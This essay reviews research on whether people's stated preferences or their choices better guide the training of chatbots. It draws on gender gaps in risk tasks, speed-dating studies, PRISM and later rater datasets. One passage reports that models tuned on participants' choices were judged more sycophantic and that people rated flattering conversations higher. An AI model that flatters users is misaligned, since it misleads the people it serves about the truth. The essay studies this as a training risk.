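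Earlier studies had found clear gender gaps in the first two tasks, but few researchers had reported results by gender for the third, which they mostly used as a side measure in experiments about other things. Filippin and Crosetto therefore asked researchers for their original data and assembled results from 54 published studies with about 7,000 participants. The gap between women and men was significant in only five of the studies.

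This count alone would be poor evidence that women and men are equally risk-averse. Women avoided risk more than men in 41 of the 54 studies and less in 12, which suggests a small but real gap. In the pooled data, women chose the safer option 5.78 times on average and men 5.46 times. The difference is highly significant but amounts to only 0.17 standard deviations. A study with 60 women and 60 men would detect a gap that small about 15% of the time.

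The average gap was 0.55 standard deviations in the Investment Game and the Eckel and Grossman task. Filippin and Crosetto also tested the difference between tasks directly, using averages of the gaps from individual studies. The average for the Holt and Laury task was 0.13, significantly smaller than for either of the other two. If a man and a woman were chosen at random, guessing that the woman is more cautious would be right about 55% of the time with a gap of 0.17, and about 65% of the time with a gap of 0.55.

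Selective publication may exaggerate this contrast. The figures for the Holt and Laury task include many studies that had never reported their results by gender, while those for the other tasks come from published comparisons of women and men. However, the same two researchers found a similar pattern when they gave all three tasks to participants from a single pool. Women took less risk than men in the other two tasks, but not in the Holt and Laury task. Only 30 men and 38 women gave usable answers in that task, so the study could have missed a small gap.

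### What the gambles have in common

The Holt and Laury task is harder to understand than the others, so its answers could contain more random error, which would make standardised gaps smaller. About 16% of participants gave inconsistent answers, such as switching to B and then back to A. Filippin and Crosetto excluded these people from the comparison and argue that the remaining answers were no noisier than those in the other tasks.

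Their evidence is the average answer divided by the standard deviation, which was higher for the Holt and Laury task (3.34) than for the Investment Game (2.06) or the Eckel and Grossman task (2.41). This is a weak test because a standard deviation includes real differences between people as well as error, and the average depends on where the scale starts. Even so, noise alone is an unlikely explanation, because the Holt and Laury task would need less than a tenth of the other tasks' reliability to shrink a gap from 0.55 to 0.17.

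The tasks also differ in the attitudes they can detect. The Investment Game can't separate people who enjoy risk from people who are indifferent to it, since both should invest everything. This would distort the gap if women were more likely than men to enjoy risk, but in the Holt and Laury data women were slightly more cautious across the whole range.

Another possibility is that people treat probabilities as higher or lower than they are. This matters more in the Holt and Laury task, where the odds vary, than in tasks where they are always 50%. When Filippin and Crosetto allowed for this distortion in their model, the small gap in risk attitudes disappeared. Misjudged odds might therefore account for the small gap in that task, but not for the larger gaps in the other tasks.

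The two remaining features, shared by the Investment Game and the Eckel and Grossman task, are a risk-free option and fixed odds of 50%. The Holt and Laury task has neither, nor does the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task, in which women and men also behaved alike.

The data can't show which of the two features, the guaranteed amount or the fixed odds, matters. In 15 studies that used a version of the Holt and Laury task with a guaranteed amount, gender gaps appeared in 20% of papers, compared with 9.5% for the standard version. But those studies came from one group of authors and differed in other ways, and the guaranteed amount had no significant effect on the gap in the pooled data. A version with fixed odds but no guaranteed amount produced a gap in one of two experiments. In *Gender differences in risk attitudes*, a later summary for a general audience, Filippin (2016) mentions only the guaranteed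 amount, writing that differences "seem to emerge when a riskless option is available". That may be right, but it goes further than the evidence in the original paper.

The gap most likely changed because the tasks measure different things. Choosing $16 for certain may reflect a liking for certainty, while choosing between two risky gambles shows how much extra risk someone will accept for a higher average payment. Women and men could differ a lot in their liking for certainty but little in how much extra risk they accept. Too little variation in the choices is a poor explanation, since the ten choices in the Holt and Laury task range from strongly favouring A to strongly favouring B. But the task never offers a certain payment as an alternative to a gamble, so people can't choose certainty over risk. Comparisons of chatbot replies could have the same limitation if, for example, only some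 pairs included a reply with no risk.

### Stated ideals and speed dates

When people describe an ideal partner, men say they care more about physical attractiveness than women do, and women say they care more about earning prospects. A survey of 10,047 people in 37 cultures found both differences. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (2008), Eastwick and Finkel tested whether they also appear when people meet.

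The participants were 163 students at Northwestern University, about half of them women. One to two weeks before a speed-dating event, they rated how important various qualities were in an ideal partner, from 1 to 9, and how much each quality would influence their decision after a four-minute date. At the event, each student had 9 to 13 such dates. After each date, they rated the other person's qualities and their own interest, and later they said yes or no to meeting again. Over the following month, most of them answered up to ten questionnaires about their matches and anyone else who interested them.

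As expected, men's stated ratings of the importance of attractiveness were higher than women's, by 0.55 standard deviations on average, and women rated earning prospects as more important by 0.35. Men and women hardly differed on personable qualities such as friendliness (0.07). If one sex tended to give higher ratings overall, all three gaps would have moved in the same direction, so scale use is unlikely to have produced them.

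The researchers measured preferences from the dates by estimating how steeply interest rose with each quality. If attractiveness matters more to men, their average slope for it should be steeper than women's. They did this for 17 measures of interest, from enjoying a conversation to wanting a serious relationship, and combined the results as correlations.

| Quality and people judged | Men | Women |
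|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness, speed-dating partners | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Attractiveness, people met elsewhere | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Earning prospects, speed-dating partners | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Earning prospects, people met elsewhere | 0.16 | 0.18 |

None of the differences between women and men was significant. A halo effect may have influenced the students' own ratings, but the researchers also found no significant gender gaps when they used the average ratings from all of a person's dates or independent judges' ratings of photographs.

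With 163 participants, the estimates are not very precise. A rough calculation from the reported p-value gives a 95% interval of −0.11 to 0.17 for women's correlation with speed-dating partners' attractiveness minus men's, so attractiveness could have mattered somewhat more to men. UT Austin's *Review of Research Calls Into Question Sex Differences in Face-to-Face Mate Preferences* (2013) summarises a meta-analysis of 95 studies from 15 countries, led by Eastwick, which also found that men and women did not differ in how much they desired attractiveness or earning prospects in partners they had met.

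Eastwick and Finkel suggest that people don't know what attracts them. When people in classic experiments were asked why they liked something, they relied on plausible but often wrong theories about what makes such things likeable. Women and men may have different theories about what they want in a partner but respond to similar things when they meet a potential partner.

The students' individual answers fit this explanation. Their stated preferences were fairly consistent over the month, but only two of the 72 correlations between those preferences and the slopes from their dates were significant and positive. Subtracting each person's average rating did not change the conclusion. These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison between women and men, because each person's slope is based on about ten dates and is unreliable.

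### When the options hardly differ

Li, Yong and colleagues defend stated preferences in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages* (2013). They object that people at a speed-dating event may be too similar in the qualities that matter. For instance, students at one selective university may have similar career prospects, so a woman who cares a lot about earnings has little reason to prefer one man over another on that basis.

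An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each extra point of earning prospects raises women's interest by 0.5 points and men's by 0.2, and everything else that affects interest has a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows the correlation between earning prospects and interest when prospects vary a lot between people and when they vary little.

| Standard deviation of earning prospects | Women | Men | Gap |
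|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 points | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The preferences are the same in both rows, but a study would need more than ten times as many people to detect the gap in the second row. Comparing slopes instead of correlations gives the correct gap of 0.3 in both rows, but narrow variation still makes the slopes imprecise.

Even the slopes can mislead if a quality matters only below some minimum. Suppose women reject any man whose earning prospects they rate below 3 but otherwise ignore earning prospects, while men ignore them completely. If everyone at the event is rated above 3, both slopes will be zero, and a larger sample of similar students wouldn't reveal the difference. Li and colleagues start from a model in which the sexes have largely similar ideals, so a difference in what each would refuse could easily go unnoticed.

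The objection is stronger for earning prospects than for attractiveness. The students' dates largely agreed about who was attractive, and attractiveness strongly predicted interest, so the students clearly differed in attractiveness. The study therefore had a reasonable chance of detecting a large difference in how much men and women cared about it. Earning prospects predicted interest only weakly in both sexes, as we would expect if the students' prospects were similar.

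Studies of older and more varied people give mixed results. Eastwick and Finkel cite an analysis of commercial speed-dating events, where the average age was 32 and people had incomes, not just prospects. Income made neither sex significantly more desirable. They also cite online dating research in which men with higher incomes received more messages, while women's incomes made no difference. Online daters can reject someone before meeting them, so that may be when preferences have their effect.

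Kurzban and Weeden (2007) found evidence of such an earlier stage among more than 10,000 customers of a speed-dating company. The preferences customers stated in their advertisements showed the usual gender differences and predicted which events they attended. If people choose events where they expect to meet suitable partners, the partners they meet will differ less in the qualities they care about, so their choices at the event will understate their preferences for those qualities.

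Researchers studying chatbot replies can guard against this problem more easily than those studying dating, because they can choose replies ranging from clearly unsafe to very safe and report that range alongside the gap.

### Partners in 43 countries

*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference-Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether people think more highly of partners who match their stated ideals. It covered 10,358 people in 43 countries, some with partners and some single. It was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the results were known.

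People's stated ideals did predict what they liked in a partner, but only weakly. When the researchers compared those ideals with a partner's qualities across 35 traits at once, the standardised effect of a good match was 0.19. Part of this came from partners who had the qualities that people in general want, and adjusting for that reduced the effect to 0.11. For single traits, the effect averaged only 0.04, so a person's rating of one quality predicts very little about what they like.

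The study also compared how important people said a quality was with how strongly it was related to their evaluations of actual partners. Both sexes underestimated the importance of attractiveness, women more than men. Men underestimated the importance of earning potential, while women overestimated it. For both qualities, the difference between women and men was therefore larger in stated preferences than in evaluations of partners.

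Partners across 43 countries vary far more than students on one campus, so narrow variation is a much less convincing explanation here. It can't be ruled out entirely, because people with partners have already rejected others who fell short. But the effects were similar for participants who had stated their ideals before their relationship began.

The gap most likely changed because the two formats measure different things. People state ideals based on what they believe will matter to them, including what they have learned women or men are supposed to want, while their responses to a partner they have met show what does matter. In the student sample, earning prospects probably varied too little to show the full size of any difference in how much women and men value them. Ideals did match partners weakly, so the stated gap is not meaningless. It may predict whom women and men look for better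 than whom they like.

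## Whether stated preferences are reliable enough to train on

Stated preferences can be unreliable in three ways. People may answer the same question differently next time, their answers may not predict what they later prefer, and a group's average may be wrong. Each can happen without the others. For example, someone may always rate the importance of safety at 95 but never favour a safer reply, so her rating is repeatable but doesn't predict her choices. If a thousand people each answer erratically, their average can still be accurate because random errors cancel out.

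### What averaging removes

Only some errors cancel out, as a simple sum shows:

answer = preference + shared bias + random error

A shared bias, such as a tendency to agree with statements, pushes the answers of everyone in a group in the same direction. Suppose women and men care equally about safety, but men's answers are 4 points too high because men agree more readily. Suppose also that answers within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, about the same as in PRISM's safety ratings.

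| People per group | Expected gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 points | ±13.9 |
| 400 | 4 points | ±3.5 |
| 10,000 | 4 points | ±0.7 |

A larger sample makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The false gap would be indistinguishable from noise with 25 people per group, but highly statistically significant with 10,000.

A bias that affects women and men equally shifts both groups' averages without changing the gap between them. If both groups mistake long replies for accurate ones to the same degree, comparing the groups won't reveal the mistake, but a reward model trained on either group's choices will score longer replies higher. Asking people again won't reveal it either, because the same habit affects their answers both times.

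### Asking the same person again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They start from Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly correlated over time. Many respondents seemed to be answering without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. When people instead weigh real considerations but form a judgement on the spot, the result is a *constructed preference*, which depends on what comes to mind.

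To look for both in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of scores that one participant gave to nearly the same material. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by 15 points or more. The researchers examined the 44 of these in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be mistakes such as careless reading, and 1 to be a real but unsettled view. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

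The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the cases don't represent PRISM's scores overall and can't show that 57% of answers, or any other share, are non-attitudes. The classification also relies on content. For example, an inconsistent score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives little reason to prefer anything.

The 20% figure is also uncertain, because Ghafouri and colleagues report a mean difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with four-fifths of them differing by less than 15. Even if all of those differed by 14, the remaining fifth would have to differ by about 63 points on average, while the 44 identical cases differed by 35. Some inconsistency could also be reasonable, because PRISM participants usually scored several replies side by side, and a reply might score high next to poor ones and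 low next to good ones.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, avoids that problem because its 100 raters scored single prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. In 71% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

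Dropping inconsistent raters to reduce noise also changed the results, reversing the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Part of this link between consistency and strictness may come from how consistency is measured. Someone who rates every alarming prompt near 100 can't give two of them very different scores, so strict raters tend to look consistent. Filtering could therefore favour strict raters, which would change the balance between demographic groups if one is stricter than another. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

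In a study of 100 raters, demographic characteristics explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency. This is mildly reassuring for comparisons between groups, because unequal noise can create or hide a gap. But a sample this small could have missed modest differences.

### Choices also change

Forced choices aren't a fixed standard for testing stated preferences. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight facts, such as the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, usually a few days apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered at random so that people wouldn't recognise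 them.

The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and so saw each repeated pair at least six times. Depending on the pair, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the participant's more frequent choice. These figures make people look more consistent than they were, because if someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, two of their answers to the same pair will differ 32% of the time. Even someone who answered six to ten times by tossing a coin would differ from their own more frequent choice in only 34 to 38% of answers.

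People changed their answers least when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more when the facts were evenly divided. They also changed their answers more when they took longer to decide or considered more of the facts. Some of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that they also need people's reasons. A developer would want to ignore the change if it came from tiredness but follow it if people had worked out what mattered to them.

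The instability also limited what models could learn. Models trained separately on each participant's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both varied than for people who were stable in both. The unstable group's errors generally increased with time since training. The study concerns laypeople's moral judgements about patients, which are probably harder than most choices between chatbot replies. It divides participants by stability, so it doesn't show whether, for example, women or men change their answers more.

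### PRISM participants two years later

*PRISM-X* brought back 530 of PRISM's participants, from 52 countries, in September 2025. By then, 32% of them used language models daily, up from 5% in 2023. The researchers showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

This is weaker evidence of stability than the percentage suggests. It is easy to agree with one's own words, and the same person might have written something quite different from scratch. When participants could edit their descriptions, 47% did, mostly in small ways. People who return to a study after two years may also have more stable preferences than those who don't. A stricter test would have asked participants for a new description before showing them the old one.

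The study gives better evidence about whether ratings and rankings agree. Each participant talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which, then rated and ranked them. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected if people had picked at random. In nearly a third of trials, the favourite changed with the format, even though the same person had judged the same conversations minutes apart.

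The averages were far more consistent. All four models used Meta's Llama, and one was the ordinary version. The researchers had tuned a second on the pooled choices of PRISM's participants and a third on both the pooled choices and the individual participant's own. For the fourth, they put a description of the participant in its instructions.

| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with ordinary model (0–100) | Weekly price people would pay, compared with ordinary model |
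|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The order is the same in every column, so hundreds of people together gave a dependable ranking even though many individuals were inconsistent. But this ranking is an average over the whole sample, and a ranking from a demographic group of 40 people would be much less certain. Averaging also did not remove the participants' shared preference for longer replies. The tuned models wrote longer first replies, and adjusting for length removed much of their advantage.

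### Predicting what people will choose

In the same experiment, tuning to each person's past choices raised ratings by only 1.5 points over tuning on pooled choices. People may want similar things from a chatbot, or a few dozen comparisons per person may be too few to learn from.

A model given a description of the participant in its instructions did worse than one given no personal information. But it also wrote the shortest replies, and most of its disadvantage disappeared after adjusting for length, so this result doesn't show that stated preferences are useless. Participants gave an average rating of 52 when the description contained only demographic facts, and 59 when it also summarised their stated preferences and earlier conversations.

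In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared statements with choices more directly. They asked 267 Americans to choose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI model that would choose on their behalf, and finally to make 13 more choices of a similar kind. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 either the first 13 choices or the written instructions and had it predict the later choices.

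| Information given to the AI model | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions written by an AI model from the participant's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the instructions people wrote if they came from the harder pairs, or from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices were less informative because nearly everyone made them the same way. Instructions written by an AI model did almost as well as the full set of choices, so text can convey the preference, but people found it difficult to put into writing. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI model's.

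Choices have a real but small advantage, and the test favoured them because it measured success against another set of similar choices, although participants could look at their earlier choices while writing, which helped them. Gambles also differ in only a few numbers, while chatbot replies differ in tone, accuracy, length and much else, so two choices would reveal far less about what someone wants from a chatbot. Chen and colleagues' mixed results on whether stated priorities predict scores in PRISM suggest that the answer for chatbots also depends on how researchers measure the replies.

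Results also varied widely from person to person. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, written instructions for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Participants couldn't reliably tell which would work better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better source, which is not significantly different from guessing. A developer who offers both a settings page and feedback buttons therefore can't assume that users will pick the one that represents them best.

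### What only a statement can express

Choices are limited to the replies on offer. If someone wants an AI to admit when it is unsure, but both replies sound certain, choosing between them cannot reveal that wish. If the person states the wish, a developer can create a reply that fulfils it. Stated preferences can also cover rare situations, such as a user in danger, that may never come up in a few conversations. And they can express a principle about how an AI should treat other people, which a user's choice between two answers to their own question seldom tests.

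What pleases people at the time may also differ from what they want on reflection. A separate AI model scored the tuned models in *PRISM-X* as more sycophantic than the others, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after the researchers adjusted for length and other traits. Yet truthfulness was the most common request in PRISM's free-text answers. Someone can sincerely want an AI that corrects her and still enjoy being agreed with, so training only on her choices would produce an AI that flatters her.

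Her statement may still not be her true preference. She may have asked for truthfulness because it sounded admirable, and she might dislike a model that corrected her often. When what she says and what she chooses conflict, a developer can show her the conflict and let her decide, which a rating or a choice alone doesn't do. Participants in *PRISM-X* also favoured methods that gave them a say. On average, they rated the acceptability of an AI that adapts to people's ratings and stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for one that infers what they want from sources such as demographics or chat history.

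### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues show how differences between raters can carry over into a trained model. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 participants and tuned models on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups at a time.

| Ratings used for tuning | Quality measured | Difference in the models' output |
|---|---|---|
| Women's compared with men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
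| Liberals' compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White compared with Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

All three differences are statistically significant. The gender difference is small compared with the effect of tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings. But tuning on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that quality by only 0.083, and the other two differences are more than half as large as that gain. Whose ratings a developer uses can therefore matter a good deal for one quality and little for another. The effects also didn't extend to other qualities. For example, models tuned on women's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness from models tuned on men's.

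These figures are averages over groups whose members often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was only 0.38 among women and the same among men, so a model tuned on women's ratings would still suit many women badly.

The ethnicity result also shows why the format matters in training. Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, and the models tuned on their ratings wrote less emotionally aware text. One possible reason is that Black participants tended to use the upper part of the scale. Whether such a habit affects the model depends on how developers turn ratings into training data. Suppose one person rates two replies 5 and 4, and another rates them 3 and 2. If the developers compare each person's own ratings, both prefer the first reply and the habit has no effect. If the developers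 count 4 and 5 as good and anything lower as bad, the first person approves of both replies and the second rejects both. The model would then learn a lower standard from a generous group than from a stricter one, even though both groups ranked the replies in the same order.

In the comparison of rating scales described earlier, Ali and colleagues recoded five-point answers into fewer categories. The two-point version left out neutral answers, so its smaller effect could come from having fewer ratings as well as less detail. A three-point version that kept the neutral answers reduced toxicity by 0.225, which is between the five-point and two-point results.

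Recoding can also hide a group gap. If everyone in one group answers "agree" and everyone in another answers "strongly agree", the groups differ by one point on the five-point scale but not at all on the two-point version.

### Reweighting the raters

Developers can also keep everyone's data and give more weight to groups with too few raters. When there are two groups, the effect on the overall average is

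change in average = (new share − old share) × gap

Reweighting the raters to match the users changes the overall average by the change in one group's share times the gap between its average and the other group's. Suppose older people are 20% of the raters and 50% of the users, and their average stated rating of safety is 5 points higher than younger people's. Reweighting then raises the overall average by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. But if the two groups choose alike, the same reweighting has no effect on the choice data.

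Reweighting the age groups equally can also move the average further from people's true preferences. Suppose a sample has 80 younger and 20 older people, and both groups really rate safety at 70, but a habit of agreeing raises older people's ratings by 10 points. The unweighted average is 72, and equal weighting raises it to 75. Random error also grows because the few older raters now count for more. The reweighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average from 64 people.

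Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adapted a method for selecting citizens' assemblies. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, in this case with quotas so that the panel resembles the population. The researchers set quotas for seven characteristics of American adults, including age, gender, ethnicity and religion, and applied them to PRISM in two ways:

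- **A single panel.** The lottery picks 145 participants, and the model trains only on their comparisons.
- **Weights for everyone.** The model trains on all participants, but each one counts in proportion to their chance of being picked. A participant with a 40% chance counts four times as much as one with a 10% chance. On average, the training objective is the same as for a single panel.

An AI model ranked the trained models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The models were thus trained on choices but judged by stated principles. The model trained on the single panel beat the one trained on all of PRISM without weights 61.8% of the time, while the weighted version won only 52.0% of the time.

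It isn't clear that better representation caused either result. The two versions differed in more than the demographic weights, because only the weighted one first gave each participant's comparisons the same total influence. The larger advantage comes from one draw of the lottery, and another 145 people might have produced a different model. Only 56 of the 145 belonged to PRISM's American part. The rest helped match American proportions of age, religion and so on, but a 60-year-old British Christian may not want the same things from a chatbot as an American one.

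Sana and colleagues' method also depends on how they turned slider scores into choices. They compared scores only within one turn of a conversation, which removes the effect of a person's general habit of scoring high or low. They counted any difference, however small, as a preference, whereas Kirk and colleagues' five-point threshold would treat close pairs as ties and drop them. Because Sana and colleagues give each person a fixed total influence, dropping some of a person's pairs gives the remaining ones more weight. A group that gives many close scores could therefore affect the model differently under each threshold, even with the same demographic weights.

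### Choosing what to collect

The best format depends on what the developer will do with the answers.

| Purpose | What to collect | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model for everyone | Choices between replies, with every group judging the same pairs | Some repeated pairs, and a tie option for a random half of raters |
| Writing principles or default settings | Free text, then importance ratings of the wishes that people mention | Questions in which one wish conflicts with another |
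| Finding where a model serves a group badly | Performance judgements of shared replies | A question about what the rater thinks is wrong |
| Adapting to one user | A short description and several difficult choices | A summary that the user can correct |
| Treating demographic groups differently | Importance ratings and choices about the same attributes | Enough people to test whether the gap changes |

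A second format is worth using when a difference between groups would change what the developer does. If the same reply wins in every group, the developer can use it for everyone without knowing exactly how much the groups' preferences differ. But if the developer would train separate models or give one group more weight because of a gap in stated ratings, it should first check whether the gap also appears in choices, using the test described earlier. A second format also helps when the available replies lack something people say they want. For example, if people ask for honesty about uncertainty and none of the replies express uncertainty, the developer should write some that do and then let people choose.

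Checking repeatability takes less work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, and with 20 pairs per person, repeating two adds only 10% to the work. If 400 women and 400 men each repeat two pairs and change about 15% of their answers, the developer could reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points in how often the two groups change their answers. It is best to leave several days between the two answers and to include difficult pairs, since easy ones will make everyone look consistent. A few reworded items would help show whether answers depend on phrasing.

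Consistency checks can't detect that raters understand a word differently if each rater always applies it in the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Asking some raters in each group to explain the word, or replacing it with several concrete questions, would show whether the groups are judging the same thing.

Other researchers can test a published gap only if they have the answers as people gave them. A dataset should include:

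- the exact wording, the labels on each scale and the starting position of any slider;
- the original scores, including ties, skipped questions and repeated answers;
- every reply that a person saw, including those they rejected, and the order on the screen;
- a code that links one person's answers across formats and sessions;
- the rules for excluding people, recoding answers, turning scores into choices and weighting groups.

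PRISM's original scores, for example, let other researchers apply a different threshold for ties or subtract each person's average.

Demographic details create a privacy risk, especially when a dataset links them to conversations about health or religion. Someone might recognise the only participant of a certain age, ethnicity and country. Developers can publish broader categories and give approved researchers access to the full data. They should also report the size of each difference between groups for every question format they used, so that readers without access can see whether the difference depended on how the question was asked.
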